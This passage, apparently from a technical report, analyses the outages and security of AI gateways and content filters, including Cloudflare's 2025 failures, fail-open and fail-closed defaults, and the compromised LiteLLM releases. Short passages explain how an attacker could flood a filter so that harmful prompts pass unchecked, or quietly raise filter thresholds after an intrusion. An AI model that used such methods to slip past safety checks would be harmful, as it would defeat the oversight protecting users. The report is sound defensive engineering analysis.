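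Cloudflare already had evidence that its products depended heavily on each other. During an outage on 12 June 2025, customers could not log in to the dashboard by any of the three usual methods (Cloudflare, 2025). Password logins needed the company's bot check, Google logins needed Workers KV, and single sign-on needed Access. The bot check and Access also relied on Workers KV, so all three methods depended on the same service.

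### The outage of 5 December

Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December 2025, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. Cloudflare reported that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handled, and later said the outage had affected 28% of applications.

Engineers turned off their firewall-testing tool with a safety switch meant for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. They had used the switch in earlier incidents, and this time they followed the written procedure. But nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results that the other set should have produced. There were none, and a bug that had been in the code for years made the proxy return an error.

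The change reached the whole network within about a minute, and automatic alerts followed two minutes later. Cloudflare identified the cause quickly but did not begin to reverse the change until 09:11. Service returned within a minute of the reversal, so engineers spent most of the 25 minutes diagnosing the problem and gaining access. As in November, Cloudflare's own security products slowed them down.

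The December outage affected only customers who were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. The newer proxy, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. Cloudflare was running both because it was gradually replacing the older one, not as a precaution, but the difference between them helped to limit the outage. This difference had helped less in November, when both proxies received the same oversized file and malfunctioned in different ways. Running different software protects against a bug in one version but may not protect against bad data that every version has to read.

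### Faults in AI gateways and filters in 2026

The faults that Cloudflare reported in its AI security products during 2026 were much smaller. In March, errors on its AI Gateway rose for 13 minutes, according to IsDown's *Increase in AI Gateway errors* (2026). Pingoru's *Incorrect rejection of 400 errors for AI Gateway* (2026) records that between 05:00 and 15:04 UTC on 1 May, after Cloudflare changed how it checks the format of requests, the gateway may have wrongly rejected some that used one of Cloudflare's built-in connections. This was a minor version of the November problem, in which a check inside a shared gateway turned away healthy requests.

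A gateway's extra functions can also fail. On 26 November, Cloudflare began investigating errors in requests to Google's Gemini 4 models from customers who paid for them through the gateway's combined billing service, according to Cloudflare's *AI Gateway* (2026). Earlier that year, some customers had trouble loading prepaid credit for about two hours on 13 February and could not buy it for about an hour on 12 March (IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026)). A company whose credit ran out during either incident could have lost access to a model that was working normally. An application with its own account at the model's provider would have avoided this problem, though the provider's billing system can fail too.

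Other faults affected protection more than service. For 21 minutes on 26 May, Cloudflare's gateway did not correctly scan certain prompts for confidential data, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026). On 27 October, AI Security for Apps began intermittently failing to detect unsafe topics, according to Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026). People using the applications might not have noticed either fault. A company that measures availability by whether requests get through would count the 21 minutes in May as normal service.

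A fault in a service that seems unrelated to security can affect a filter. On 10 February, Cloudflare had a problem with the free allowances on Workers AI, the service it uses to run AI models. For about an hour, the errors also affected products that depended on it, including Firewall for AI, according to IsDown's *Workers AI* (2026). A prompt filter in a separate product is not independent if that product relies on a shared service to run its model.

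Other companies had similar problems. Portkey, which also sells an AI gateway, reported a major outage at 18:18 UTC on 26 November and at first gave no cause or workaround, according to outages.live's *Portkey* (2026). OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) shows that errors rose on 9 November across 14 parts of the company's developer service, including the moderation service that customers use to check text for harmful content.

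The effect of the OpenAI fault would have depended on which models a customer used. If the customer used OpenAI's moderation service to check replies from another company's model, the model could have kept working while the check failed. If both the model and the moderation service came from OpenAI, the fault affected both. That would have been worse for the customer's service but perhaps safer, since a model that isn't replying can't send out unchecked replies.

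### Outages that a central gateway may prevent

The best evidence for central operation is PayPal's reported availability of 99.999% for its gateway. In a Google Cloud customer story, Manoharan of PayPal gives the same figure for the company's most critical AI uses on Google's infrastructure, but those are different systems, so this does not confirm the gateway figure.

A single outage as long as the main part of Cloudflare's in November would use up about 35 years of the downtime allowed at 99.999% availability. Given PayPal's figure, the gateway probably had no such outage during the period measured, but a short period is weak evidence of how likely one is. A gateway that has a large outage once every six years on average still has about an 85% chance of getting through any given year without one.

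A central gateway can also protect its users from other companies' outages. If a provider's model stops responding, the gateway can send the request to another provider without any work from the application's developers. Drawing on experience at the communications company Twilio, Manuja (2026) explains in *Productionizing LLM Gateways* that for this to work, the substitute model has to behave compatibly, and the company has to test that enough capacity will be available. The gateway also has to switch before it starts to pass on a streamed reply, because otherwise the user may already have read part of the first model's answer. A central team can do this work once for all applications.

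There is also some evidence that central management prevents mistakes. Of the four types of device Potharaju and Jain studied, intrusion-prevention devices had the smallest share of problems caused by wrong settings. They attribute this to a central system that continuously monitored the devices and immediately corrected policy violations. But the devices still handled traffic separately, so this supports central control of the rules more than it supports a single shared gateway.

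No company appears to have published a count of the outages that it avoided through central operation. Such a count could change the overall verdict. Suppose a gateway serves 100 applications, and their main model provider has six half-hour outages a year. If the gateway switches successfully in five of them, it saves

100 × 0.5 × 5 = 250 application-hours

A three-hour gateway outage loses 300 application-hours. If that happens every year, the applications would be slightly better off connecting directly to the provider. If it happens once in six years, the average loss is 50 application-hours a year, and the gateway is clearly worthwhile. The company needs to know how much time is lost to gateway outages and how much is saved by successful switches, but it is likely to keep a better record of the outages.

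### Large outages and how often they happen

The Cloudflare cases show how far a fault in a shared system can spread. One oversized file disrupted websites, storage, logins and competing AI services on the same morning, and one mistaken change in December affected more than a quarter of the company's traffic within about a minute. A fault in one application's own filter could not have done this. A private AI gateway serves far fewer applications than Cloudflare's network, but its failure can disrupt many of them across an organisation at once.

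The cases provide much less evidence of how often a shared gateway fails. Cloudflare's November outage was the first in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. It lasted three hours, which averages about half an hour a year over six years. The median firewall in Potharaju and Jain's study was down for about 53 minutes a year (about 99.99% availability), and the worst 5% were down for about 88 hours or more. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out Cloudflare's other outages and a standby would have kept traffic flowing during some of the firewalls' downtime. Still, a customer of a shared service may have less downtime overall than one that runs its own equipment, even though all the service's customers are cut off at once.

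Counting notices on status pages does not settle whether one gateway makes outages worse. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) lists between 73 and 95 Cloudflare incidents a month from April to October 2026, and at least one incident was open during every hour of September. Cloudflare's network was not down for that whole month. The list covers every product and level of severity, so a billing fault that affects a few customers counts as one incident, just as a worldwide outage would.

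The durations are unreliable too. Cloudflare posted its notice about the ten-hour fault of 1 May only after the fault was over, so Pingoru lists 16:15 as both its start and its end. Anyone who added up the durations in such a list would count those ten hours as zero.

Public records also over-represent large failures at large suppliers. Cloudflare published a detailed account of its worst day, but a company whose private gateway stops for three hours has little reason to tell anyone. The same is true of 40 teams whose separate filters each break for an afternoon at different times of the year. Those failures could add up to more lost work than one gateway outage, and probably nobody outside the company would hear of them. A fair comparison would need similar companies, some with a shared filter and some with separate ones, to record every failure the same way for several years, including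 failures that let traffic through unchecked.

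## What happens to requests when a filter fails

In November 2025 Cloudflare's proxy blocked traffic because of an error in how it loaded a file, not because anyone had decided that unscored traffic was too dangerous to let through. An organisation can decide in advance what a filter should do when it fails. The filter can fail closed, which stops the service to maintain protection, or fail open, which keeps the service running unprotected.

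Failing stale, which means filtering with the last available rules, only postpones the choice between allowing and blocking requests. The organisation still has to decide how long to trust the old rules and what to do if they are missing too. A pattern that recognises card numbers rarely needs updating, but a list of suspicious addresses may be out of date within hours. Old rules also don't help if the classifier has crashed or the gateway can't reach it.

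### Bypass switches and low memory

Some network appliances let the owner choose what happens to traffic when the power fails. One is Fortinet's FortiWeb, which protects web servers and can sit unnoticed in the middle of a network cable. Fortinet's *Fail-to-wire for power loss/reboots* describes two settings. "PowerOff-Bypass" makes the appliance act like a piece of wire when it loses power, so connections pass through unscanned, while "PowerOff-Cutoff" breaks the connection.

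An appliance with power can still run short of memory, which all its functions share. Fortinet's *Conserve mode* explains that, by default, a FortiGate firewall enters a reduced mode when it is using 88% of its memory and leaves that mode when use falls to 82%. At 95% it drops all new connections.

Between those limits, the result depends on the settings. The antivirus proxy's default setting, "pass", lets traffic through without going through the proxy, so every other check that relies on the proxy stops too. The "off" setting blocks new connections that need the proxy and ends existing ones if they need more memory. A third setting, "one-shot", keeps skipping the proxy after memory recovers, until someone changes the setting or restarts the firewall. If the owner forgets about it, traffic could go without virus scanning for months.

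The intrusion-prevention engine has a separate setting with the opposite default, so when memory is low it drops new connections that need its inspection. With default settings, one box can therefore pass files unscanned while refusing other traffic. Defaults also change between versions. Intrusion prevention failed open by default in the older FortiOS 5.0, according to Fortinet's *Configuring fail-open*. The US military's security baseline for these firewalls, which the security company Tenable turned into an automated audit, requires both engines to fail closed.

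The low-memory mode can be triggered without an attack. *FortiGate Devices with 4GB RAM may enter the Conserve Mode* (nkorea, 2024) explains that some smaller models can enter it during signature updates if certain intrusion-prevention or application-control features are on. With the default settings, an update meant to strengthen one check could switch off another. According to an article on Fortinet's support forum, the intrusion-prevention engine can also fail open under ordinary traffic if the buffer that feeds it is too small, while a buffer that is too large uses up memory and may push the firewall into the low-memory mode.

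### PayPal's rules and Cloudflare's

PayPal's engineers asked what should happen to a request if each component on its path broke. The table gives the answers that Sasidharan and colleagues report:

| What fails | What the gateway does | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The control service | Rejects the request | Closed |
| The evaluation of an access rule | Denies access | Closed |
| The evaluation of a spending rule | Denies the request if the rule is in force, or only logs the error in shadow mode | Closed or open |
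| A data-protection check | Does not send the request | Closed |
| A reload of the policy | Keeps the last good version | Stale |
| The policy or list of models, at start-up | Refuses to start | Closed |
| The metrics service | Handles traffic as usual | Open |
| The caller's connection, partway through a reply | Still records the usage | None: the request has already passed |

They reason that an access rule isn't really a rule if it silently lapses during an outage, whereas a fault in measurement should never stop traffic. The metrics service can fail open with little harm because the proxy sends it a copy of the traffic and never waits for it. The drawback of keeping an old policy is that a model an administrator has just barred stays available until the new version loads. Refusing to start is safe as long as other copies of the gateway are still running, but it would be a serious problem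 if every copy restarted at once with the same invalid policy.

Cloudflare's bot filter now keeps its old file if a new one is unreadable, and fails open if it has no old one. In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare identified two places where a better response would probably have spared its customers the November outage. The filter could have used safe default values when it received the bad file, at worst losing its latest fine-tuning. Failing that, the proxy could have let the traffic through with a passing score. For other products, Cloudflare decided case by case whether reduced service was better than none. It also expected to let customers make that choice for some services, according to its report on the December outage.

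The blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) argues that such decisions trade one risk for another. Failing open should give Cloudflare fewer outages, but it will also let more unscored traffic reach customers' websites.

Failing closed can also lead people who need the service to find a way round the filter. *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (Krebs on Security, 2025) reports that during the November outage some customers moved their websites off Cloudflare to get them working again and lost its protection, in effect failing open by hand. A developer whose AI gateway is down might do the same by using a personal account at a model provider. Unlike a planned bypass, this would leave the company with no log of what the developer sent.

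### The harm one unchecked request can do

PayPal and Cloudflare can both be right, because an unscored visit to a website usually does little harm and a prompt full of payment data can do a lot. Failing open costs less than failing closed when

*h* × *c* × *L* < (1 − *h*) × *D*

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that a working filter would catch, *L* is the average loss from one that gets through, and *D* is the cost of stopping one legitimate request. The figures below are invented, but they show how far the answer can move:

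| | Spam score | Leaked card number | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share (*h*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share caught (*c*) | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from one miss (*L*) | $0.02 | $2,000 | $100 million |
| Cost of one wrongful stop (*D*) | $0.50 | $1 | $1 |
| Failing open, per 1,000 requests | $9.50 | $3,600 | $90,000 |
| Failing closed, per 1,000 requests | $250 | $998 | About $1,000 |

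A mail filter should fail open even if half the messages are spam, because each spam message wastes only a few seconds of someone's time and staff can move it to the junk folder later. In November 2025, Cloudflare's email filter lost a source of information about senders, but Cloudflare kept delivering mail and saw no critical effect on customers. Some automatic moves of messages between folders also failed, and staff corrected them afterwards.

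For card numbers, the break-even loss is about $550. The loss may be lower than that if the number would go to a model provider contractually bound to delete it, and failing open could then be reasonable. If the number might appear in a reply to another customer, the loss could be far higher. The company can therefore set the rule separately for each application. It can also keep a simple pattern check inside the gateway, so that prompts still get some screening if an outside detection model fails.

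The $100 million for a biological weapon assumes a one-in-10,000 chance that an answer leads to an attack costing $1 trillion. Nobody knows that chance well, and if it were a hundred times smaller, the two options would cost about the same. But two points favour failing closed. The calculation assumes that the harmful share of requests stays the same when the filter is down, but it could rise because a determined person can keep asking until a request gets through. Also, nobody can withdraw a dangerous answer, whereas a bank can cancel a card.

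Most companies' gateways will rarely receive such a request, so this decision falls mainly to the model's provider. Anthropic already lets a less capable model answer when its biology filters are triggered, and a provider could do the same when a filter is unavailable, rather than refuse everyone. That would lower *D* without giving anyone unfiltered access to the strongest model.

### What current services do by default

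Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers, fails open. Microsoft says that if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The reply carries the normal success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the field for the filter's results. Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists checking for that message as a best practice, and an application that doesn't check will treat an unfiltered reply as one that passed the filter.

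Google's filter, Model Armor, behaves similarly when it protects Gemini models on Google's platform. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the check if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. A customer may therefore not find out that the filter has crashed. In blocking mode, the platform still reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a successful reply doesn't prove the check ran, and advises logging skipped checks separately from clean results.

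The same filter can fail closed when another company's software calls it. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, rejects the request by default if Model Armor returns an error, according to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*. MuleSoft's gateway also fails closed by default. The model platforms may put availability first because they serve every kind of customer, whereas companies usually install a gateway to enforce rules. This is a guess based on only a few products.

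These defaults can interact badly. Suppose a company sets its gateway to fail closed but relies on Microsoft's filter to check the replies. When that filter is down, the gateway still receives an ordinary success code, so it detects no failure and passes the reply on. To fail closed, the gateway has to read the field for the filter's results and treat an error there as a failed check.

### Replies and tasks that stop halfway

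If a check fails partway through a streamed reply, the user has already read the beginning. The gateway has also sent a success code, so it can't turn the reply into an ordinary error.

How much of a reply the user has seen when a filter fails depends on how the filter handles streams. F5's AI security product and Cloudflare's data-loss prevention hold back the whole reply until they have scanned it, so if the check fails, the user gets an error instead of half an answer. Amazon's model service scans one or more pieces at a time before releasing them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Microsoft's default is similar. If the filter fails on the tenth piece, the user already has nine checked pieces, and the gateway must either cut off the reply or send the rest unchecked.

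Microsoft has also offered approved customers a faster mode that sends text immediately and checks it afterwards. It promised to signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. A signal that late could still block most of a long set of instructions, but the user would already have seen all of a 16-digit card number, even though the filter was working. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, which covers another gateway that uses Google's filter, warns that unsafe text may appear briefly before the reply stops.

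PayPal avoids part of the problem by handling streamed replies inside the proxy, so a fault in an outside service can't interrupt the text unless the application's data-protection rules also cover replies.

Agents are harder to stop safely because they act between checks. Suppose a support agent at the insurance company issues a refund and then tries to record it in the customer's file. If the tool-action filter fails between the two steps and the gateway fails closed, the customer has the money but the file doesn't show it. Another agent, or the same one after a restart, may then pay the refund again.

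Long tasks make this likely even with a reliable filter. If each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing and a task needs 50 checks, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

About one task in twenty would stop partway if the gateway failed closed, or include an unchecked step if it failed open. An unchecked step in an agent's task can do more damage than a single unchecked question, because an instruction hidden in one web page can influence everything the agent does afterwards.

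A company can make stopping less harmful by having the agent save its progress, so it can resume when the filter is working again. The company can also give each action a unique number, so the payment system ignores a second request for the same refund. PayPal uses such a number to make retries safe when administrators change its list of models. The gateway can check that the filter is working before the agent takes a step that is hard to undo, though the filter may still fail a moment later.

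### Filters that run out of time

A filter under heavy load can be running correctly and still miss its deadline. In a simple model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and the time each check takes also varies at random, the share of checks that take longer than *t* seconds is

*e*^(−(*m* − *a*) × *t*)

Here *m* is the number of requests the filter can check per second, and *a* is the number that arrive per second. Suppose the filter can check 100 a second and the gateway waits one second for each result. At 90 requests a second, almost every check finishes in time. About 14% are late at 98 requests a second, and about 37% at 99. A 10% rise in traffic, from 90 to 99, is therefore enough to make the outcome of more than a third of requests depend on the failure setting.

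Real filters won't follow this formula exactly, but most queues lengthen sharply as they near capacity. A company that tests its gateway only when traffic is light may never see a timeout. Automatic retries can lengthen the queue further, because each late check adds another request.

An attacker can exploit either setting by flooding the filter with long prompts. If the gateway fails open, the attacker can then send a harmful prompt through unchecked. If it fails closed, the flood stops everyone's work. Limiting how much each caller can send helps in both cases, as does reserving some of the filter's capacity for the applications where a missed request would do the most harm.

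### Wrong scores from a working filter

All these settings work only if the gateway detects that a check has failed. During the November 2025 outage, customers on Cloudflare's older proxy got no errors, but all their traffic received a bot score of zero. Normal scores run from 1 to 99, and low scores indicate a bot, according to Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.score*. A shop that blocked every request scoring below 30 would have blocked its human customers too. Cloudflare customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed no effect.

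The proxy had finished handling each request and passed on a score, so a setting for failed checks would not have applied. Cloudflare's documentation now says that a score of zero means the filter didn't evaluate the request, not that the request is safe or human. But a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks these unevaluated requests, as if they were certainly from bots.

The same mistake could be harder to notice in an AI gateway. Harm filters usually give safe text low scores, so a gateway that reads a missing score as zero would let everything through, and few users would report that. The gateway can prevent this by keeping "no result" separate from every real score and treating it as a filter failure, so that its setting for failing open or closed applies.

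A broken filter may still return plausible scores. A company can catch some of these faults if it checks each new policy with known harmful and harmless requests and keeps sending them between updates. These test requests must take the same route as real ones. On a Microsoft support forum, a customer reported that a content filter worked when they tested the model directly but did not seem to apply when an agent called the model. A reply mentioned similar reports from other users but gave no confirmed cause.

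## What an attacker gains by breaking into the gateway

Once an intruder controls the gateway, it no longer matters whether the company set it to fail open or fail closed. The intruder can turn off filters, read traffic and copy any keys stored there. Attackers have broken into network appliances for years, and in 2026 they also targeted AI gateways.

### Why a security appliance is worth attacking

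An appliance at the edge of a network has to accept connections from strangers and examine whatever they send. Its antivirus scanner, for example, unpacks compressed files, including any that an attacker may have built to exploit a bug in the scanner. An attacker who succeeds can gain far-reaching control, because the appliance runs with high privileges to handle every connection and change network settings. If the appliance decrypts web traffic, the attacker can also read employees' passwords and messages. Many appliances also store credentials for other systems, such as the staff directory they use to check logins.

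A public web server also accepts connections from strangers, but a company can keep it in a separate part of the network, where an intruder can reach little else. The appliance separates that part from the rest, so an intruder who controls the appliance can open a connection between them.

Each added function brings more code for attackers to try. Suppose a company uses five functions, and each has a 2% chance per year of a flaw that attackers exploit before the company repairs it. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is

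1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

That figure is the same whether the functions share one appliance or run on five, but an attacker may gain more by breaking into a shared appliance. Exploiting a flaw in a spam filter on its own machine exposes the mail, while the same flaw in a shared appliance may also expose the firewall rules and the decrypted web traffic.

Features that guard against outages also add code. For example, companies run firewalls in clusters so that one can take over when another breaks. In November 2026, Fortinet fixed a flaw that could let an attacker run commands as "super admin" on clustered firewalls (Bailey, 2026, *CVE-2026-126259*). No known attacks had used the flaw at the time.

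### Flaws that attackers have exploited

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the main official record of flaws that attackers have used, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. US federal civilian agencies must deal with each flaw by a set date. Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, suggests that other organisations treat the dates as a benchmark.

In November 2026 the catalogue contained 32 Fortinet flaws, 14 of them with known use in ransomware attacks, according to 0dayNews' *Fortinet Vulnerabilities & Exploited CVEs (32 on CISA KEV)*. Fifteen were in FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls, either alone or together with the company's web proxy. Another tally, *Fortinet Vulnerabilities*, gave 26 in early June, and six additions between July and October account for the difference. For SonicWall, Bissett (2026), in *SonicWall SMA 1000 Under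 Active Attack*, counts six entries since January 2025 for a single product line. The additions in 2026 include:

| Added | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| January | FortiOS, FortiManager and FortiAnalyzer | Firewall software, management console and log analyser |
| 16 July | FortiSandbox (two flaws) | Runs suspicious files in isolation |
| 27 July | FortiOS | Firewall software |
| 2 September | SonicWall SMA 1000 (two flaws) | Gives staff remote access |
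| 9 September | FortiOS and other Fortinet products | Firewall software, among others |
| 1 October | FortiMail | Filters email |
| 16 October | Several Fortinet products | Various |
| 6 November | SonicWall SonicOS | Firewall software |

The January flaw let attackers bypass the login on all three products, as Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in multiple Fortinet products*. A company that kept its firewall, console and log analyser on separate machines would still have had the same weakness in each. SonicWall's November flaw also concerned logins. Someone with a valid password for one login method could avoid the second proof of identity required for another. Kovacs (2026), in *SonicWall Patches Exploited SonicOS Vulnerability That Weakens VPN Logins*, reports that SonicWall fixed seven flaws together and describes only this one as exploited.

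CISA gave agencies three days to deal with the flaws in SonicWall's SMA 1000, one of which had the highest possible severity score. The attacks came only weeks after a wave of ransomware attacks (Jones, 2026, *SonicWall urges immediate patching of chained vulnerabilities*). Other flaws had been public for much longer. Fortinet had warned in January about a flaw that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws on 9 September (Security NEXT, 2026, *「FortiOS」や「NetScaler」など脆弱性4件の悪用を警告*). CISA also added flaws in Citrix's NetScaler and Cisco's firewall management software that day, so the problem extends beyond SonicWall and Fortinet.

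Management consoles are especially valuable to attackers. In October 2024, CISA (2024) added a flaw in FortiManager, which companies use to manage many Fortinet firewalls at once, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The software failed to check who was giving it instructions. Two years later, 0dayNews reported on research by Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, into an attack on a telecom company. The intruders had combined the FortiManager flaw with the flaw that CISA added on 16 October 2026 to plant hidden software on a FortiGate firewall. Anyone who enforces one policy through separate gateways faces a similar risk. Running the gateways on separate servers stops many faults from spreading, but an intruder in the console that manages them can reach them all.

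### What the counts leave out

Attackers gain more from studying a product with many users, which is the monoculture argument from their side. Fortinet's 32 entries therefore do not show that its appliances are less safe than those of a maker with three. Suppose one maker has 500,000 appliances in use and 1,000 break-ins a year, and another has 20,000 appliances and 100 break-ins. The first has ten times as many break-ins, but the yearly risk to each appliance is 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for the second.

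Counts of published flaws also rise when people search harder for them. In November 2026 Fortinet released fixes for about 100 flaws, many of them found with the help of advanced AI models (Arghire, 2026, *Fortinet Patches Nearly 100 Vulnerabilities*). *Fortinet Vulnerabilities* lists 1,125 published flaws since 2005, so that batch equalled almost two years' worth at the earlier average. Fortinet had added the models to its product testing (gHale, 2026, *Fortinet Product Fixes Include AI Security Testing*). A company that tests its products thoroughly and publishes the results can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

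CISA's count of exploited flaws is less affected by this kind of testing. In June, its catalogue included 26 of the 1,125 published flaws, about 2.3%. But an entry shows only that someone exploited the flaw, and there could have been one victim or thousands.

A better measure would be the share of each product's users who suffer a break-in. Insurers are well placed to calculate this because they know which customers make claims and can learn which firewall each one uses. They would have to compare companies with similar size and security staff, since the buyers of one product may be easier targets for other reasons. To test bundling itself, they would need to compare users of unified appliances with users of separate devices.

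The catalogue provides a little evidence on bundling. The SMA 1000 mainly provides remote access, yet it had six entries in under two years. A device that faces the internet and decides who may log in attracts attackers even if it does little else. A company that bought FortiMail and FortiSandbox as separate products instead of a single appliance would also have had several urgent repairs to make in 2026, but a break-in through one of them would probably have exposed less than a break-in through the single appliance.

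### The malicious LiteLLM releases

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, on PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the suspected entry point was Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. Attackers had already taken over Trivy and probably used it to steal the credentials for publishing new LiteLLM versions.

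The malicious versions searched each computer for secrets, including cloud keys, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines, and sent what they found to the attackers. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* counts more than 50 kinds of secret, among them keys for AI providers. Trend Micro calls gateways "high-value collateral" because they gather so many keys in one place, although the attackers were not targeting AI systems in particular.

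LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says about three hours. Developers downloaded LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day, which at a steady rate is roughly 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions, so neither figure is a count of victims.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, a $10 billion startup that provides training data to AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company acknowledged a major data breach. The security company SOCRadar describes an August 2026 analysis that found the exposure began five days earlier with the scanner Trivy and touched more than 2,500 organisations. That number includes organisations exposed through Trivy, so it overstates the harm from the gateway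 software alone.

A researcher named Callum McMahon found the attack by luck while testing a plug-in that had installed LiteLLM automatically. He noticed it because a bug in the malicious code made computers run out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the code could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, were safe because the image uses fixed versions of its components and did not rely on the malicious packages. LiteLLM's own cloud service was also safe. The risk was to people whose systems automatically fetched the newest version of LiteLLM from PyPI, often because another program depended on it.

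The incident is weaker evidence against a central gateway than it first appears, because LiteLLM is both a gateway that a company can run as a shared service and a library that developers can build into individual applications. A company with 40 applications that each fetched the latest library had 40 ways to install the malicious code, while a single gateway built from the official image would not have installed it. Still, if the malicious code had reached a shared gateway, it could have taken the keys for every application at once.

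The attack also shows that a defence can give attackers a way in. A scanner needs wide access to the software it examines, just as an antivirus engine does in an appliance. An organisation that adds a security tool to its build process has to trust the tool's maker and everyone who can publish its updates.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated environments and stricter checks. It also began signing its container images so that customers could verify their origin, although a valid signature does not prove that the contents are safe. On 21 October 2026, the company's own process built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM acknowledged that its earlier improvements had not prevented this.

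### Flaws in the gateway's own code

Attackers have also exploited flaws in LiteLLM's own code, including one in the code that checks callers' keys. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, someone without an account could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it, gaining access to the credentials it managed. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May 2026.

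The first attack came 36 hours after a widely used public database listed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. The attackers went directly to the parts of the gateway's database that held callers' keys, provider credentials and configuration. Sysdig, the security company that observed the attack, saw no one use stolen keys or create new ones, and did not call it a confirmed break-in. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, says that LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its reward programme for researchers and fixed it before announcing it. It adds that the damage depended partly on whether outsiders could reach the gateway over the network.

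An edge firewall has to be exposed to the internet, but a company can often put its AI gateway on an internal network that only its own applications and staff can reach. Hostile text can still get to the gateway in customers' messages, uploaded documents and the results of tool calls.

CISA added a second LiteLLM flaw in June. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw let anyone with a valid account run commands on the gateway's machine through a feature for previewing a tool server before saving its settings. Keeping the gateway on an internal network gives less protection against this flaw, because an attacker needs only one stolen employee account. A convenience feature thus created a way into everything else on the same machine. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* shows that CISA announced the flaw together with one in a Check Point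 network security gateway.

These flaws were ordinary software mistakes of the kind appliance makers have been repairing for decades, and none involved fooling a safety filter. This part of the appliances' record therefore applies almost unchanged to AI gateways.

They also make it harder to decide when to update. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later one. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malicious code but contained the key-checking flaw, as did version 1.83.0, the clean release that followed on 30 March. A company that waits a week before installing any new version would have avoided the malicious releases in March, but might still have been running a vulnerable version when the attacks began in April. It could install urgent security fixes quickly and delay other updates, provided it can verify that an urgent fix is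 genuine.

### What an intruder could reach

The provider keys are the easiest things to sell or use. A thief can run up bills on the company's account and may be able to read any files or past conversations the provider keeps. The company can cancel a key once it discovers the theft.

Prompts and replies reach the gateway in readable form, and once stolen they cannot be taken back. When PayPal's gateway substitutes a customer's details, it keeps the originals during the request, so an intruder there could see both. An intruder might also change a reply on its way back. If the reply tells an agent which tool to use, the change could lead to a false refund or an altered customer file.

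Control over the filter rules is a less obvious gain, but it may last longer. An intruder who raises one threshold can let harmful requests through without causing an error or an outage. An intruder who can only read the rules can still learn which applications have no data-loss prevention and which topics the filters don't cover.

An attacker who gets into the gateway's logs can see months of activity, not just the traffic that passes during the break-in. How much the logs expose depends on what the company records. PayPal's usage records mainly show who called which model, how much text it processed and what the call cost. The theft of a log of full conversations would be far more damaging.

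Secrets can also end up in logs by accident. On 18 March 2026, six days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM reported that a fault in how it recorded the output of some safety filters had copied credentials into its spending logs and diagnostic records. Anyone allowed to read those logs might have been able to read the credentials too. If the filter and the spending log had been separate products, the credentials could have leaked this way only if one product had passed them to the other.

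"Centralizing access also concentrates risk," write Sasidharan and colleagues, engineers at PayPal. They conclude that the gateway's security must meet the standard required for the most sensitive work it handles. Otherwise, a company might protect the gateway like an ordinary developer tool because most of its traffic is routine, even though it also handles payment data.

### One guarded store or many scattered keys

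However, the provider keys exist with or without a gateway. When applications connected directly to providers, PayPal's engineers could not revoke keys centrally or reliably link a call to the person who had authorised it. After a theft, security staff would first have had to find out which keys existed.

The attack on Trivy shows why complete revocation matters. On 1 March 2026, Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, disclosed an earlier break-in and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at the same time, and the attackers may have obtained some of the new ones. On 19 March they used credentials that still worked to take over the scanner. That takeover probably led to the LiteLLM compromise five days later.

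After that compromise, the Python advisory that Schaumann (2026) circulated in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* told users to assume that attackers had seen any credential available to LiteLLM, and to replace them all. A company that keeps its credentials in a central store can work through a list, but one without a central store has to search every affected machine, and any key it misses will still work.

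The comparison can be put in numbers. Suppose a company has forty provider keys, and each application that stores its own key has a 5% chance of losing it in a year. A gateway could hold all forty instead. The table counts "key-days", meaning the number of stolen keys multiplied by the days before someone revokes them:

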